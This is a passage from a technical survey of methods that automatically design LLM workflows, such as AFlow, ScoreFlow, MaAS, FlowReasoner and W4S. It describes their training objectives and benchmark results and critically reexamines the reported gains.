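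Meta Agent Search did worse here than a plain call, which averaged 72.8. *BayesFlow* later found a much smaller gap between AFlow and Meta Agent Search on a slightly different group of question sets. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) as the executor, AFlow averaged 76.2 and Meta Agent Search 73.1. With the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, the averages were 59.9 and 56.6.

According to the abstract of the AFlow paper, smaller models can also outperform GPT-4o at 4.55% of its cost. That figure comes from HumanEval alone, and the cost table in the appendix shows only a tie at that cost. One plain GPT-4o call per problem solved 93.9% of the test problems for $0.64 in total. A workflow found with GPT-4o-mini and run with DeepSeek-V2.5 also solved 93.9%, for $0.029. The two workflows that beat GPT-4o scored 94.7% and cost 5.9% and 8.1% as much. The test set is four-fifths of HumanEval, or 131 problems,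 so their lead is about one problem. These costs don't include the search for the workflows.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that different executors need different workflows. On HumanEval, GPT-4o-mini scored 94.7% with the workflow designed for it and 90.8% with the one designed for DeepSeek-V2.5, which is below self-consistency at 91.6%. DeepSeek's score dropped less, from 94.7% with its own workflow to 93.9% with GPT-4o-mini's. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better with GPT-4o-mini's workflow than with DeepSeek's, and for these two models both workflows matched or beat the hand-made designs.

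To see how much the operators help, Zhang and colleagues repeated the GSM8K search without them. AFlow still reached 93.1%, against 93.5% with operators and 92.8% for the best hand-made design, although it improved more slowly. The meta-agent wrote its own ensemble, which solves a problem algebraically, with diagrams, and by starting from an estimate, then compares the solutions in a final call. The paper presents this as an independent discovery. But the standard instructions to the meta-agent list ensembles among the methods to consider and explain how they work, so the idea probably came from the prompt.

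AFlow needs a score, which limits it to tasks with checkable answers unless a judge supplies one. For open-ended writing, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o score the outputs on a 20-point scale. When asked for a 20,000-word novel in a single call, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined. After eight rounds, AFlow had a workflow that wrote an outline, character profiles and then chapters, and it produced 27,000 words. The judge and three paid readers ranked the last version first. In a second test, on research proposals, they agreed on the best and worst versions, but the judge's scores ranged only from 17.6 to 19.7, while the readers' ranged from 9.7 to 19.1.

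Zhang and colleagues also argue that AFlow will eventually reach the best workflow if the meta-agent always has some chance of proposing an improvement. Random guessing would eventually reach it too, and AFlow's search stops after 20 rounds, so the argument doesn't show that AFlow finds the best workflow in practice.

### Extracting operators from examples

AFlow's operators come from people who already knew which steps help with mathematics, code and reading comprehension. Other tasks may need different steps. In *A2Flow*, Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2025) have a model derive the operators from solved examples, then run AFlow's search with them.

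DeepSeek-V3 first writes a small program for each example in the validation set, with each step as its own block. It then groups and merges similar blocks. In the third stage, it turns the merged blocks into general operators by following six parallel lines of reasoning, refining each over three rounds, and combining the results. A Python interpreter checks the code at every stage and sends errors back for repair. For ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the method produced a planner, an executor and a validator from 33 examples.

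A²Flow also adds a memory that gives each operator the outputs of all earlier steps, whereas an operator in AFlow normally receives only what the previous step passes on.

The A²Flow paper reports that, with GPT-4o-mini as the executor, A²Flow averaged 81.5 on the six question sets and AFlow averaged 79.6. On five of the sets, its AFlow scores match those Zhang and colleagues originally published, but it lists 90.9 for HumanEval instead of their 94.7. Using the original HumanEval score raises AFlow's average to 80.3 and reduces A²Flow's lead from 1.9 points to 1.2.

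A²Flow's gain over AFlow is larger on tasks that AFlow's operators don't fit. On ALFWorld and TextCraft, a crafting game, with DeepSeek-V3 as the executor, A²Flow averaged 38.4% and AFlow 32.2%. ReAct, a simple agent that alternates reasoning with actions, averaged 25.9%. In ALFWorld rooms of a familiar type, A²Flow scored 25.0%, ReAct 22.0% and AFlow 17.1%.

It is less clear that the extracted operators caused the improvement. When Zhao and colleagues tested the parts separately on MATH, the extracted operators scored 53.9% without the memory, below the 56.2% of AFlow's hand-written operators, and 58.5% with the memory. Nobody tested the hand-written operators with the memory, a combination that might have scored highest. The method also still needs worked examples from human experts.

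### Sampling workflows by probability

*BayesFlow* drops the operators. The meta-agent gets one function that calls a model and, for coding tasks, another that runs code against public tests. The search also has a different aim, which is to draw a varied set of good workflows where AFlow looks for a single best one. The target is a probability distribution:

$$q(s) \propto p(s)\, e^{R(s)}$$

Here $s$ is a workflow, $p(s)$ is the chance that the meta-agent writes it without seeing any scores, and $R(s)$ is its validation accuracy between 0 and 1. Workflows with both high $p(s)$ and high $R(s)$ are the most likely.

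The meta-agent writes a workflow one commented step at a time. In the main experiments, the method keeps ten unfinished workflows. In each round, the meta-agent adds a step to each of them, finishes each one in several different ways, and runs the finished versions on the validation questions. An unfinished workflow's weight is the average of $e^{R}$ over its completions. A refiner modelled on AFlow then picks one of the three best finished workflows and makes one edit. It does this ten times and adds each result to the pool. The method draws ten new unfinished workflows from the pool in proportion to their weights, so good beginnings tend to be drawn more often. At the end, it returns the finished workflow with the highest validation score from any round.

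This makes it possible to judge a program that cannot run yet, a problem AFlow avoids by always editing complete programs. The researchers prove that, without the refiner, the distribution of samples approaches the target distribution as the number of samples grows. With the refiner, this guarantee no longer holds, but the drift stays within a bound that grows with the number of steps.

The target distribution favours accurate workflows only weakly. Accuracy is scored from 0 to 1, so a workflow that is right 70% of the time gets only $e^{0.2} = 1.22$ times the weight of one that is right 50% of the time. The refiner favours high scores much more strongly because it divides them by 0.1 before taking the exponential, which turns the same gap into a factor of 7.4. The final choice is the workflow with the top score and does not use the distribution.

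With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the executor, BayesFlow averaged 80.8 across benchmarks, against 76.2 for AFlow. With Qwen2.5-7B, the averages were 63.4 and 59.9. Each figure is a mean over three searches, so these comparisons are more reliable than most in this literature. HotpotQA lowered AFlow's average with Claude, because AFlow sometimes failed to return a working design there and scored 64 ± 18. Without HotpotQA, BayesFlow's lead is 2.8 points, mostly from MATH (69.4 against 60.1). AFlow was slightly ahead on GSM8K and on MMLU-Pro, a difficult general knowledge test.

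BayesFlow's search produces more varied workflows than AFlow's. The researchers ran the eight best workflows from each method on 100 MATH problems with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At least one of BayesFlow's eight was right on 86 problems, and at least one of AFlow's on 81. With only four workflows from each, the figures were 85 for BayesFlow and 65 for AFlow. BayesFlow also scores each candidate once, while AFlow scores it five times, and BayesFlow used fewer tokens in most of the settings the researchers measured.

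### Structure outside, prompts inside

A single edit in AFlow may change a prompt or add a step, and the search treats both alike. A new step with a poor initial prompt may therefore fail before its prompt is tuned. *FLOWBOT* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) uses an outer loop to edit the structure, a list of steps in plain English, and an inner loop to tune each step's prompt while the structure stays fixed.

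Both loops use *textual gradients*, which are written criticisms passed backwards through the workflow's steps, much as a neural network passes an error signal backwards through its layers during training. A model first compares the final output with the correct answer and writes what the last step should have done differently. It then uses that criticism, together with the input and output of the step before it, to criticise that earlier step, and continues back to the start. Another model call rewrites each prompt using the criticism from a batch of five examples. For every batch, FlowBot makes two passes, each with one structural edit and five rounds of prompt updates, and keeps the version with the best validation score.

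One training example shows how this locates a fault. The question asks for the founding year of the university whose basketball team G.W. Leach led, and the answer is 1846, for Bucknell University. Step 4 of the workflow extracted 1846 correctly. Step 5, meant to verify the answer, wrongly linked Leach to the University of Kentucky and changed the year to 1865. The criticism traced the error to step 5 and confirmed that steps 1 to 4 had worked. The updated prompt for step 5 tells the model to cross-check sources and to keep several candidates when it is unsure.

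Yu and colleagues compared FlowBot with AFlow on the usual six benchmarks, with GPT-4.1 mini (2025) as designer and executor for both methods. FlowBot averaged 84.8 and AFlow 80.5. Most of the difference comes from DROP (92.3 against 79.7) and GSM8K (96.0 against 86.2). FlowBot also led on HotpotQA and, marginally, on MATH, but trailed by about a point on each of the two coding benchmarks.

AFlow's GSM8K score looks suspiciously low, because GPT-4o-mini, an older model, solved 92.7% with one plain call. According to the published call counts, AFlow reached its best validation score on GSM8K after about 1,300 model calls. Five runs of the one-call template over a fifth of the 1,319 test problems take 1,320. So the search apparently never improved on the blank template, and the comparison on that set is between FlowBot and a model with no prompt. The 430 calls reported for MBPP fit the same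 pattern.

Yu and colleagues also tested FlowBot with parts removed, averaging five runs on two versions of HotpotQA. In the version where the workflow must search Wikipedia, the full method scored 72.8%, tuning prompts alone scored 60.1%, and merging the two loops into one scored 61.7%. When the documents come with the question, the scores were 80.2%, 72.1% and 79.3%. Keeping the loops separate added 11.1 points on the harder version, where the workflow has to include retrieval, and 0.9 points on the easier one.

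Larger executors gained less from the method. On the retrieval version, Qwen3.5-4B improved from 41.7% to 68.1%, while Qwen3.5-397B improved from 68.2% to 74.0%. Prompt tuning alone produced all but 0.8 points of the larger model's gain.

### Several objectives at once

All these methods return the workflow with the highest accuracy, but a user may also care about other things, such as cost. A search that combines these goals into one score, for example accuracy minus a cost penalty, has to start again whenever the weights change. *MoFlow* (Lu, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single search that covers many possible weightings.

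MoFlow stores a *Pareto front* at each node of its search tree, where AFlow stores one score. A Pareto front is the set of options that no other option beats on every objective. For example, if one workflow scores 85% with nine calls, another 80% with three, and a third 78% with five, the front contains the first two, because the third scores lower than the second and uses more calls. MoFlow tracks five objectives: accuracy, total tokens, the number of calls that must run one after another, consistency over repeated runs, and robustness to rewording of the question.

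MoFlow is also much closer to textbook tree search than AFlow is. The root is an empty workflow, and each step down the tree adds or changes one part. Each trial draws random weights for the five objectives and uses them to walk down the tree. At each step, a model proposes up to four edits, the search picks one that looks promising for those weights or that it has rarely tried, and the model turns the edit into one of up to three concrete versions. When a workflow is complete, MoFlow runs it and passes the five results back up the path, discarding any set of results that another set beats. A user can then supply any weights, and MoFlow looks up the matching workflow without another model call.

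MoFlow cannot run an unfinished workflow either. BayesFlow completes such a workflow several times, whereas MoFlow trains a small neural network to predict the results from the workflow's structure and runs a few cheap completions only when the prediction is uncertain. In the offline variant, the network trains on logs from earlier searches, and the new search runs no workflows.

Lu and colleagues compared MoFlow with six other methods on six question sets, using GPT-5 Mini (2025) in every role. They reran each of the other methods for eleven different sets of weights, but searched only once with MoFlow. They measured *hypervolume*, the size of the region of possible results that a method's workflows match or beat. MoFlow averaged 24.0, or 24.4 in its offline variant, followed by Meta Agent Search with 21.7. AFlow averaged 20.4. MoFlow had the best result on four of the six question sets.

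The test sets were small, with 20 problems for AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, and 50 for each of the others. When Lu and colleagues repeated the AIME comparison with three other models, MoFlow came second each time, and its average over all four models was 24.9 against 24.0 for Meta Agent Search. The offline variant used about 2% of the online search's tokens, but its predictor had learned from online searches on the same six tasks, which have to be run first. On AIME, the single online search used 132 million tokens to run workflows, whereas the rivals used between 6 and 29 million for each set of weights. MoFlow therefore saves tokens only for users who expect to change their priorities several times.

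## Training a generator to write a workflow for each question

AFlow's best program for school mathematics runs all its steps on every problem, even those GPT-4o-mini solves in a single call, and has no other approach to try when a problem is unusual. *Score-Flow* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows both failures with two GSM8K problems. An elaborate workflow gets the first wrong because it reasons more than necessary about a problem that needs little arithmetic. The second needs much more arithmetic, and a simple workflow makes a calculation error that a program and a review step would have prevented.

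A trained generator reads each question and writes a workflow for it. The generator can be a small open model run on a laboratory's own hardware, whereas AFlow and Meta Agent Search use a paid commercial model for every design. Training can also use more of the results. AFlow shows its meta-agent a few failed questions per round, so most runs contribute only to an average score. Gradient-based training, which adjusts the model's weights a little after each example, can use every pair of workflows that scored differently.

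### How ScoreFlow turns scores into training data

ScoreFlow's generator is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from 2024. Its prompt contains the question, a template workflow with one model call, and descriptions of operators adapted from AFlow's. The prompt also includes a suggestion to match the workflow's complexity to the problem's, and an instruction not to write anything about the problem into the workflow. Wang and colleagues leave the problem itself to the executor because it is the stronger model. As a result, the workflow's structure varies with the question, but its prompts are generic, such as "Can you break down the problem into smaller steps?"

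Training takes three rounds. In each, the generator writes eight workflows for every validation question and replaces any that crash or run too long. GPT-4o-mini executes the workflows. For mathematics and code, it runs each one three times, and the score is the share of correct answers. For the two reading datasets, the score is F1. Two workflows for the same question with different scores form a *preference pair*, in which the higher-scoring workflow is preferred. The researchers tune the generator on 2,000 sampled pairs (600 for HumanEval) and use the updated model in the next round.

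Eight workflows make 28 possible pairs, but only pairs with different outcomes become training data, so a question that all eight solve or all eight fail adds none. The generator learns only from questions where the choice of workflow mattered or the executor was inconsistent, and a preference pair alone doesn't show which.

### Direct preference optimisation, with scores

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on preference pairs. It makes the winner more probable relative to the loser, and it measures the change against a frozen copy of the model from before the training. For a question $x$ and a workflow $y$, let

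$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training writes $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the frozen copy, and $\beta$ is a constant. At the start $r$ is zero for every workflow, and it becomes positive for workflows that the model has become more likely to write. DPO minimises $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $w$ is the winner, $l$ is the loser, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.69 when $r_w$ equals $r_l$ and 0.13 when $r_w$ is larger by 2.

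Plain DPO samples all pairs equally often and ignores the size of the gap. Wang and colleagues found that it converged slowly on their data, and they blame errors in the scores. Their variant, Score-DPO, uses the scores in two places:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_{(w,l) \sim P^*}\left[\log \sigma\big(s_w r_w - (1 - s_l)\, r_l\big)\right], \qquad P^*(w,l) \propto (s_w - s_l)^3$$

The scores $s_w$ and $s_l$ lie between 0 and 1. The cube determines how often a pair is sampled during training, and the factors inside the sigmoid determine how strongly the pair changes the generator's probability of producing each workflow.

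| Winner's and loser's scores | Sampling weight | Term inside the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.512 | $0.9\,r_w - 0.9\,r_l$ |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.008 | $0.6\,r_w - 0.6\,r_l$ |
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.008 | $0.9\,r_w - 0.3\,r_l$ |
| 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.008 | $0.3\,r_w - 0.9\,r_l$ |

Training draws the first pair 64 times as often as any of the others. In the third pair both workflows are good, so the loss mostly raises the winner's probability and barely lowers the loser's. In the fourth both are poor, so the loss mostly lowers the loser's probability.

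The cube matters because three runs give only a rough score. If two workflows each solve a question half the time, their scores after three runs each differ in 69% of cases, and plain DPO would train on a meaningless preference. One workflow gets all three right and the other none in only 3% of cases. The cube gives that gap 27 times the weight of a one-run gap.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a workflow's influence on the training objective rises with its score as long as $r$ stays within certain bounds, which any value between −1 and 1 satisfies. On average across three question sets, 91% of samples had $r$ in that range.

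### What ScoreFlow gained

The table shows the share of test questions solved with GPT-4o-mini as the executor. Wang and colleagues also tested two replacements for Score-DPO: plain DPO and supervised tuning, which trains the generator to imitate only the winning workflows.

| Question set | Self-consistency | AFlow | Supervised tuning | Plain DPO | Score-DPO (ScoreFlow) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
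| HotpotQA | 74.0 | 77.9 | 84.0 | 84.1 | 86.0 |
| DROP | 83.2 | 83.5 | 82.3 | 84.2 | 86.2 |
| HumanEval | 92.9 | 92.9 | 93.4 | 95.9 | 95.9 |
| MBPP | 71.3 | 82.9 | 82.0 | 82.9 | 84.7 |
| GSM8K | 88.6 | 90.8 | 89.8 | 91.7 | 94.6 |
| MATH | 53.8 | 55.8 | 54.8 | 60.4 | 64.4 |
| Average | 77.3 | 80.6 | 81.1 | 83.2 | 85.3 |

ScoreFlow's abstract gives its improvement over existing baselines as 8.2%. This matches its lead over the average of all eight baselines, six of which were designed by hand. Its lead over AFlow, the best baseline, is 4.7 points and is largest on MATH and HotpotQA. In this comparison, AFlow designed its workflows with GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet used in its own paper. *Do We Always Need Query-Level Workflows?* later found that AFlow's best single workflow scored within 1.5 points of ScoreFlow on four of these datasets.

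Supervised tuning already matches AFlow on average, but only because of HotpotQA. It trails AFlow on four of the other five sets. All the trained versions score at least 84% on HotpotQA, so their high scores may come from something they share, perhaps the final call that ScoreFlow adds to every workflow to extract the answer. The training method matters much more on MATH, where Score-DPO beats supervised tuning by almost ten points. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that first trains a separate model to predict the scores, averaged 81.3.

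Wang and colleagues tested other exponents on three datasets. On MATH, squaring the gap gave 61.4%, cubing it 64.4%, and raising it to the hundredth power 59.2%, which is below plain DPO. At that power, only pairs with a perfect winner and a complete failure have much weight, so training ignores most of the data. The pattern was the same on MBPP. These comparisons used test scores, which may slightly overstate the cube's advantage.

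Wang and colleagues trained the generator with GPT-4o-mini as the executor, but it also worked with other executors on HumanEval. With GPT-4o, its workflows solved 97.7% of the problems, against 94.7% for AFlow and 96.2% for debate. Replacing Llama with Qwen2.5-7B as the generator lowered the score by at most one point, or little more than one problem, with any of the four executors.

For HumanEval, the executor calls in ScoreFlow's training cost $2.26, and AFlow's search cost $4.61. On the test questions, ScoreFlow's workflows cost $0.23, AFlow's $0.20 and a plain call $0.05. These figures include only API charges, so they leave out the two GPUs that tuned ScoreFlow's generator and the generator's own call for each question.

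The sample workflows in the paper's appendix look much alike. Those that use the Programmer operator all combine two or three drafts, written from different generic instructions, with a vote, a Python check and a final review. The generator seems to vary its designs less than the method allows.

### MAS-GPT: imitation alone

In *MAS-GPT*, Ye, Tang and colleagues (2025) train the generator with supervised tuning alone and concentrate on building the training examples. They collected more than 40 base designs, including debate, self-consistency and some of their own, and ran every design on every question in a pool drawn from mathematics, code and general knowledge, with Llama-3-70B as the executor.

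Many designs can solve the same question, and a model trained on a different design each time has no clear pattern to learn. So the researchers grouped similar questions and gave each group the design that solved the most of its questions. A strong model then adapted the design to each question, for example by removing a biology expert from a workflow for a physics problem, and explained why the design fits. The researchers kept the adapted version if it scored no worse than the original. This produced 11,442 training examples with 7,580 distinct workflows, which they used to fine-tune Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

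The grouping mattered most. When the researchers paired each question with a random design that had solved it, accuracy on MATH fell from 68.7% to 60.3%. On GPQA, which was not in the training data, the same change lowered accuracy by less than a point. Without training, the base model could not write effective workflows.

MAS-GPT's lead over other methods depends on the executor. The second column shows the best of ten hand-made or adaptive methods by average accuracy.

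| Executor (all 2024) | Best other method | MAS-GPT | Question sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 61.6 (self-consistency) | 65.5 | 8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.3 (self-consistency) | 70.5 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 74.3 (DyLAN, which selects agents during the run) | 74.5 | 5 |

About half of the lead with Llama-3-70B comes from GSM-Hard, where MAS-GPT solved 62.4% of problems and self-consistency 47.2%. Llama-3-70B also determined which designs went into the training data, so the generator may have learned what suits that model in particular. Ye and colleagues report a gain of 13.3 points with the reasoning model o1-preview on AIME 2024, but that is only four of the competition's 30 problems.

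### MaAS: sampling from a learned distribution

In *Multi-agent Architecture Search via Agentic Supernet*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025) train a small network, rather than a language model, to generate workflows. Their system, MaAS, builds a workflow in up to four layers from a fixed list of operators. At each layer, the network, called the controller, scores every operator based on the text of the question and the operators already chosen. It then selects operators from the highest score down until their combined score passes a threshold. One option on the list is to stop, so an easy question can finish early. On two easy questions, the controller gave the stop option probabilities of 0.37 and 0.47 at the second layer, while harder questions went on to further layers.

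The training objective is accuracy minus a penalty for tokens. For each training question the system samples four workflows, runs them, and gives workflow $k$ the weight

$$m_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_i p_i} - \lambda \frac{C_k}{\sum_i C_i}$$

where $p_k$ measures whether the workflow reached the right answer, $C_k$ is its token cost, and $\lambda$ is at most 0.01. The controller then shifts probability towards workflows with high weights. If two of the four are right, each of those gets a weight just under 0.5 and each wrong one a weight just below zero. Accuracy dominates, and cost separates workflows that are otherwise equal. MaAS also revises the operators themselves with textual gradients, the written criticisms that FlowBot uses.

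With GPT-4o-mini, MaAS averaged 83.6% on five mathematics and coding benchmarks, against 82.3% for AFlow and 78.9% for self-consistency. The difference in cost was larger. On MATH, at 2024 prices, training MaAS cost $3.38 against $22.50 for AFlow's search, and answering the test questions cost $0.42 against $1.66. MaAS had its clearest lead in accuracy on GAIA, a varied set of assistant tasks involving web browsing and file reading, where it solved 20.7%, against 8.0% for AFlow and 16.6% for the best other system.

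Zhang, Niu and colleagues also removed parts of MaAS one at a time. Without the option to stop early, the cost per question rose by 65% on HumanEval and 21% on MATH, while accuracy fell by 1.4 and 0.3 points. Without the textual gradients, accuracy fell by 2.7 and 3.6 points. In these tests, most of the accuracy gain came from improving the operators, which all questions share, while fitting the workflow to each question mainly saved money.

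### FlowReasoner: reasoning, then revision

*FlowReasoner* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a generator that reasons at length before it writes a workflow, then revises the workflow based on how it performed. The training starts from versions of Qwen with 7 and 14 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1.

The training examples came from the full R1 model, which designed workflows for coding problems over several rounds and received the results of running the workflow after each round. Each example joined the reasoning from all rounds into one text, followed by the final workflow. The small models were tuned on about 1,400 such examples.

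Reinforcement learning came next, using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO samples several outputs for the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. It makes the above-average outputs more likely and the others less likely, and limits how far one update can move the model.

FlowReasoner's reward combines the share of tests the solution passes, the complexity of the workflow's code and the diversity of the workflow. The paper doesn't give their weights. Each round of revision gets its own reward, normalised against the other samples. The first three rounds don't count, and after that each round counts 10% more than the one before. This favours reasoning that leads to improvement in later rounds over a good first guess.

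Reinforcement learning added little to supervised tuning. It raised the 7B model's overall score from 78.9% to 80.5% and the 14B model's from 81.5% to 81.9%. The 14B model's gain is about three problems out of roughly 770. With supervised tuning alone, the 14B model scored 2.6 points higher than the 7B model.

### Doubts about FlowReasoner's comparison

The 14B model scored 81.89 overall on three coding benchmarks, against 76.81 for MaAS, the best competing method. The benchmarks were HumanEval, MBPP and BigCodeBench, which has more practical tasks that use many software libraries.

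At test time, FlowReasoner goes through ten rounds for each problem. In each round it writes a workflow, the executor runs it three times, and the pass rate guides the next revision. FlowReasoner then returns the workflow with the highest pass rate. Gao and colleagues define the pass rate by comparison with the ground truth and describe no separate tests for revision. They say they chose coding because its benchmarks supply test cases for this feedback, and the printed workflows take those test cases as an input. Several paste them into the executor's prompt.

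As the paper describes it, the tests that guide revision are the benchmark's own. The paper labels its results pass@1, the share of programs that pass on the first attempt, but they are closer to best-of-ten results. A generator with a one-in-five chance of writing a successful workflow in each round would write at least one within ten rounds on 89% of problems. Access to the tests also helps when a task description is vague. One MBPP problem asks for the number of characters in a string that have vowels as neighbours, and the tests show how to treat the edge cases. FlowReasoner scored 18 points higher than a plain call to its executor on MBPP, six points higher on BigCodeBench and two points higher on HumanEval.

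Someone who already has a full set of tests could use FlowReasoner in the same way and get useful results. Its performance is weaker evidence of how well it would work on problems for which nobody has written tests.

The methods also used different executors. FlowReasoner ran on o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. For the other automated methods, Gao and colleagues kept the settings from the MaAS paper, which ran every method on GPT-4o-mini. Consistent with this, the scores for Meta Agent Search are nearly the same in both papers (84.3 and 84.2 on HumanEval, 68.5 and 68.1 on MBPP). Gao and colleagues also tested whether FlowReasoner transfers to GPT-4o-mini, and those results allow a fairer comparison.

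| Method | Executor | BigCodeBench | HumanEval | MBPP | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plain call | o1-mini | 57.7 | 95.4 | 74.2 | 71.4 |
| LLM-Blender (ranks several answers and merges the best) | o1-mini | 59.5 | 96.4 | 78.7 | 74.2 |
| FlowReasoner-14B | o1-mini | 63.5 | 97.3 | 92.2 | 81.9 |
| AFlow | GPT-4o-mini, by the MaAS settings | 59.8 | 94.2 | 82.4 | 75.6 |
| MaAS | GPT-4o-mini, by the MaAS settings | 60.3 | 95.4 | 84.2 | 76.8 |
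| FlowReasoner-14B | GPT-4o-mini | 59.8 | 94.5 | 82.3 | 75.6 |

The last overall score is calculated from the three separate scores, using the weights implied by the published averages. With the same executor, FlowReasoner scores lower than MaAS on all three sets and ties with AFlow overall. FlowReasoner was trained with o1-mini, so switching executors may have lowered its scores, but it also benefited from test-guided revision. The five-point lead over MaAS is therefore not evidence that FlowReasoner designs better workflows.

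FlowReasoner leads hand-made methods by 7.7 points when all of them use o1-mini as the executor. The comparison lacks a control in which o1-mini works alone with the same tests and ten attempts, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the workflows and how much from retrying until the tests pass. W4S, covered in the next section, trains the skill of revision itself.

### Generators for tasks outside the training data

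ScoreFlow's main results come from a generator trained and tested on the same kind of question. Two papers from 2026 present generators meant to work on new tasks without another search.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compose for Cross-domain Agentic Workflow Generation*, noticed that the best workflows for code, mathematics and reasoning reuse a few patterns, such as analysing a problem from several angles and merging the answers. Their system, CapFlow, adds a small set of adapters (compact changes to the weights) to a frozen model. Each adapter is meant to capture a reusable skill in workflow design. For each question, a small network picks and blends a few adapters, and the resulting model writes the workflow in one pass. The training data pair each question with both successful and failed workflows, so that training can credit the adapters responsible for success. The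 researchers report that one pass beats search methods that use 20 rounds, including on unseen kinds of task.

In *From Search to Synthesis*, Luo, Qin and colleagues (2026) train Qwen3-8B to write one workflow for a whole task from a description of the task and the available operators. Their method, MetaFlow, also uses supervised tuning followed by GRPO. The reward for a workflow is its accuracy over a batch of questions, and all workflows in a group run on the same batch so that none scores higher just because its questions were easier.

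With GPT-4o-mini as the executor, MetaFlow averaged 78.8% on four datasets, against 82.5% for ScoreFlow and 78.3% for AFlow. On MATH, which was not in its training data, MetaFlow scored 61.0%, while AFlow scored 55.8% after searching on MATH itself. On MBPP, MetaFlow trailed AFlow by more than five points. Luo and colleagues took the other methods' scores from the ScoreFlow paper. They describe MetaFlow as needing a single inference, but for these results they generated 20 workflows per task and kept the best on 50 validation questions, which took 1,000 workflow runs per task.

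Luo and colleagues also gave the generator an operator absent from its training, a document search tool, and had it write 100 workflows for HotpotQA. With the cheap model Qwen-Turbo as the executor, 31 of them scored zero, probably because of syntax errors or misuse of the operator. The average accuracy was 29%, compared with 46% for a simple hand-made design that searches once and then reasons. The best workflow reached 74%, but the generator needed 76 attempts to produce one that beat the simple design. A broken workflow does more harm here than in ScoreFlow because it fails every question in the task, not just one.

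## Training a designer to revise workflows over several steps

Most generators in the previous section write a workflow in a single attempt. ScoreFlow's generator gets no feedback on the workflow it has just written. MetaFlow generated its 100 workflows for HotpotQA independently, so a syntax error in one could recur in later ones. An engineer, by contrast, runs each version, looks at what failed and revises it. If workflow design is a sequence of decisions like this, a generator should be trained to improve a workflow after seeing it fail.

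Search methods already revise their workflows, but they use a model that was not trained to do so. Nie, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-for-Strong*, argue that these methods make poor use of their history, and they found Meta Agent Search no better than independent sampling. FlowReasoner did train a model to revise workflows, but apparently used the benchmark's own tests to guide it. Nie and colleagues' system, W4S, trains a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, to design workflows for stronger models whose weights it cannot change, such as GPT-4o-mini. They also see a safety advantage, since developers could train a small designer to avoid harmful workflows, although W4S's training did not include this.

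### State, action and feedback

W4S treats design as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice. At each step an agent in some state takes an action, and its environment returns a reward and a new state. Here the state is a text, which the designer receives as its prompt:

$$s_1 = [I;\, T;\, W_0;\, f_0], \qquad s_{i+1} = [s_i;\, a_i;\, f_i]$$

The first state holds the instructions $I$, a task description $T$, an example workflow $W_0$ and, if available, its results $f_0$. Each step adds the designer's action $a_i$ and the feedback $f_i$.

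An action is a written analysis of what went wrong so far, followed by a complete Python function. W4S fixes only the function's inputs and outputs and supplies a few helpers that call the executor, run code, extract an answer or try a program on public tests. Unlike AFlow, it has no list of ready-made operators. W4S first runs the new function on one validation question. If it crashes, the designer gets the error message and up to three chances to fix the bug. The repair prompt forbids try-except blocks, which would hide the error.

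The feedback comes from two halves of the validation data. The *private* validation set supplies only an accuracy score. The *public* set supplies examples of wrong answers, each with the question, the executor's answer and the correct one. Scoring the workflow on questions the designer has not read presumably guards against overfitting, because the designer could write hints into the workflow for questions it has read.

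### Rewards and training data

The reward for step $i$ depends on the private score $v_i$:

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v_i \text{ beats every earlier score} \\ 0.5 & \text{if } v_i \text{ beats only the previous score} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the starting workflow scores 60 and three revisions score 55, 58 and 62.

| Revision | Score | Best earlier score | Previous score | Reward |
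|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 2 | 58 | 60 | 55 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 62 | 60 | 58 | 1 |

The reward does not depend on the size of an improvement. MBPP's two halves have 86 validation problems in total, so one extra correct answer, perhaps a lucky one, can raise the reward from 0 to 1.

W4S collects its training data before training, because running workflows during training would be slow and expensive. At each step, the designer writes five candidate workflows. The one with the best validation score becomes the next step, and the other four stay in the data as one-step examples. Five question sets, with up to ten steps each, give at most 250 candidates. After dropping the very poor ones, Nie and colleagues had 212 *trajectories*, or recorded sequences of states, actions and rewards.

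To save computation, W4S cuts these sequences after two steps, uses the latest workflow as the new starting point, and resets the score to beat. In the example above, the third revision would start from the workflow that scored 58. A score of 59 would then earn a reward of 1, even though it is below the original 60. The designer therefore practises making one or two improvements at a time, and it works the same way when it designs for a new task.

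### An error in the printed objective

For each step, let $\ell_t = \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ be the log of the probability that a designer with weights $\theta$ takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. Let $w_t = e^{r_t/\tau}$ be a weight that grows with the reward, where $\tau = 0.4$ controls how strongly the rewards count. The paper's printed training objective adds the two:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t (\ell_t + w_t)\right]$$

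This formula cannot work as intended. The rewards are fixed by the time training starts, so the second term is a constant. Adding a constant doesn't change which weights are best, so the designer would learn to imitate good and bad revisions equally.

Nie and colleagues call their method reward-weighted regression, and its usual form multiplies the two terms:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t w_t\, \ell_t\right]$$

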